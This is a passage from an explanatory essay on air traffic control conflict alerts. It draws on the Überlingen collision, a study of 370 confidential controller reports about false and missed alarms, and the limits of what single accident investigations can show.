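The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance systems issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller did not know this and repeated the instruction to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended. The Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision.

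The controller first gave the instruction before any cockpit advisory, so it did not contradict one. It became dangerous because it came so late, and a working visual alert might have prompted it sooner. Karlsruhe's experience suggests the controller could have had about two minutes instead of 43 seconds, although the two centres' systems may have had different settings.

The absence of an alert is reassuring only if the software is working. With the invented probe described earlier, about one unflagged pair in 1,900 is in conflict. If someone switches the probe off, no pair is flagged, and one in 100 is in conflict. An unflagged pair looks the same on the screen either way, so a controller who doesn't know the probe is off will underestimate the chance of a conflict by a factor of about 19.

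Überlingen shows how this can happen, but it doesn't prove that the controller relied on the alert. He may have missed the conflict because the delayed airliner occupied his attention, and he might have missed it even if he had known about the maintenance. There is stronger evidence that the centre left him to work two positions when it had also removed part of the system meant to catch his mistakes. A clear sign on the display that the visual alert was off would have given him a reason to look more often, or to call his colleague back.

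### What 370 confidential reports contain

Most dangerous events don't end in a collision, and American controllers can report them confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. In an FAA-sponsored study, *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (2021), Ruskin, Corvin and Rice searched controllers' reports from 2015 to 2020 for the words "alarm", "alert" and "warning". They found 370 relevant reports, of which 169 came from en route centres, 123 from terminal facilities and 78 from towers. The reports mentioned the conflict alert 195 times and the warning for aircraft flying too low 139 times.

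The researchers classified each event by whether the controller had noticed the problem before the alert. For the conflict alert, they counted 97 cases in which the controller noticed the problem first and 88 in which the controller apparently recognised it only after the alert. An alert is most useful in the second group, which makes up 45% of the total. In the FAA's recordings of en route traffic, by contrast, controllers first responded after the alert in about one case in eight. People are more likely to file a report when something has surprised them, which probably explains much of the difference. The researchers had to infer many classifications because the reports often did not state when the controller noticed the problem.

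Several kinds of complaint recur in the reports that Ruskin and colleagues reproduce.

- Frequent false alerts led controllers to dismiss true ones.
- Alerts came too late to be useful, as when a runway warning sounded after an aircraft had already touched down.
- Controllers did not know the rules. One crew thought that a runway alert left the decision to them, when they had to send the approaching aircraft around.
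- A low-altitude warning flashed, but the controller heard no sound.

One report comes close to describing the cry-wolf effect directly. A controller saw a low-altitude warning for an aircraft at 6,000 feet and took it for another error, because the same warning often flashed for aircraft at safe altitudes. The minimum altitude on that route was 6,400 feet. The controller wrote that erroneous warnings "desensitize us to those alerts", but had also misremembered the minimum, so the false alerts were not the only cause. People explaining their own mistakes also have a reason to mention faulty equipment, as with the losses of separation that official reports blamed on URET.

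The researchers then interviewed three former controllers, who complained of too many alarms, identical sounds and difficulty telling which console was sounding. One recalled conflict and low-altitude alerts going off 100 times a day in a tower. Some controllers had covered the loudspeakers to muffle them. Some of these accounts may be out of date. One interviewee remembered the same beep for both alerts, but the study lists different sounds for them in current terminal equipment, and the en route system uses no sound.

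In the interviews, the former controllers complained mostly about unnecessary alarms. But in the written reports where the researchers could judge the equipment, they counted 36 misses and 17 false alarms. The number of reports is a poor measure of how common a problem is, because a controller who hears dozens of false alerts in a shift is unlikely to report each one, while a missing alert is unusual enough to report.

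Ruskin and colleagues acknowledge that the reports are voluntary and unverified, and that only some of those submitted enter the database. Their search words would also have missed any report of an incident in which an alert failed to appear and the controller did not mention it.

### What one accident can establish

Accident investigations and incident reports don't show how often alerts prevent collisions. If the Washington controller had ordered the helicopter to turn and it had missed the jet, the NTSB would probably not have spent a year studying the alert. Investigators therefore can't calculate a success rate or judge whether a system that failed once is good overall.

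Hindsight also makes the alert before a fatal collision look clearer than it was. A tower with 100 alerts a day has 36,500 a year, and in most years none of them precedes a collision. Readers of the Washington timeline know which of the five alerts mattered, but the controller heard the same sound and saw the same flashing letters each time, and a crew told him twice that they could see the jet.

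A single case can still disprove a general claim. The Washington collision happened despite a working alert and a prompt reaction, so these are not always enough to prevent a collision. Überlingen showed that controllers do not always know when part of their alert system is off.

An investigation can also establish facts about equipment that are true whether or not the accident was typical. The software that produced the Washington alert was built to give every alert the same look and sound, whether the conflict is routine or severe. The FAA could change that design without first finding out how many controllers it has misled. To learn whether a new design leads controllers to give better instructions, the FAA would have to test it in simulations that include a few real emergencies among many harmless alerts.
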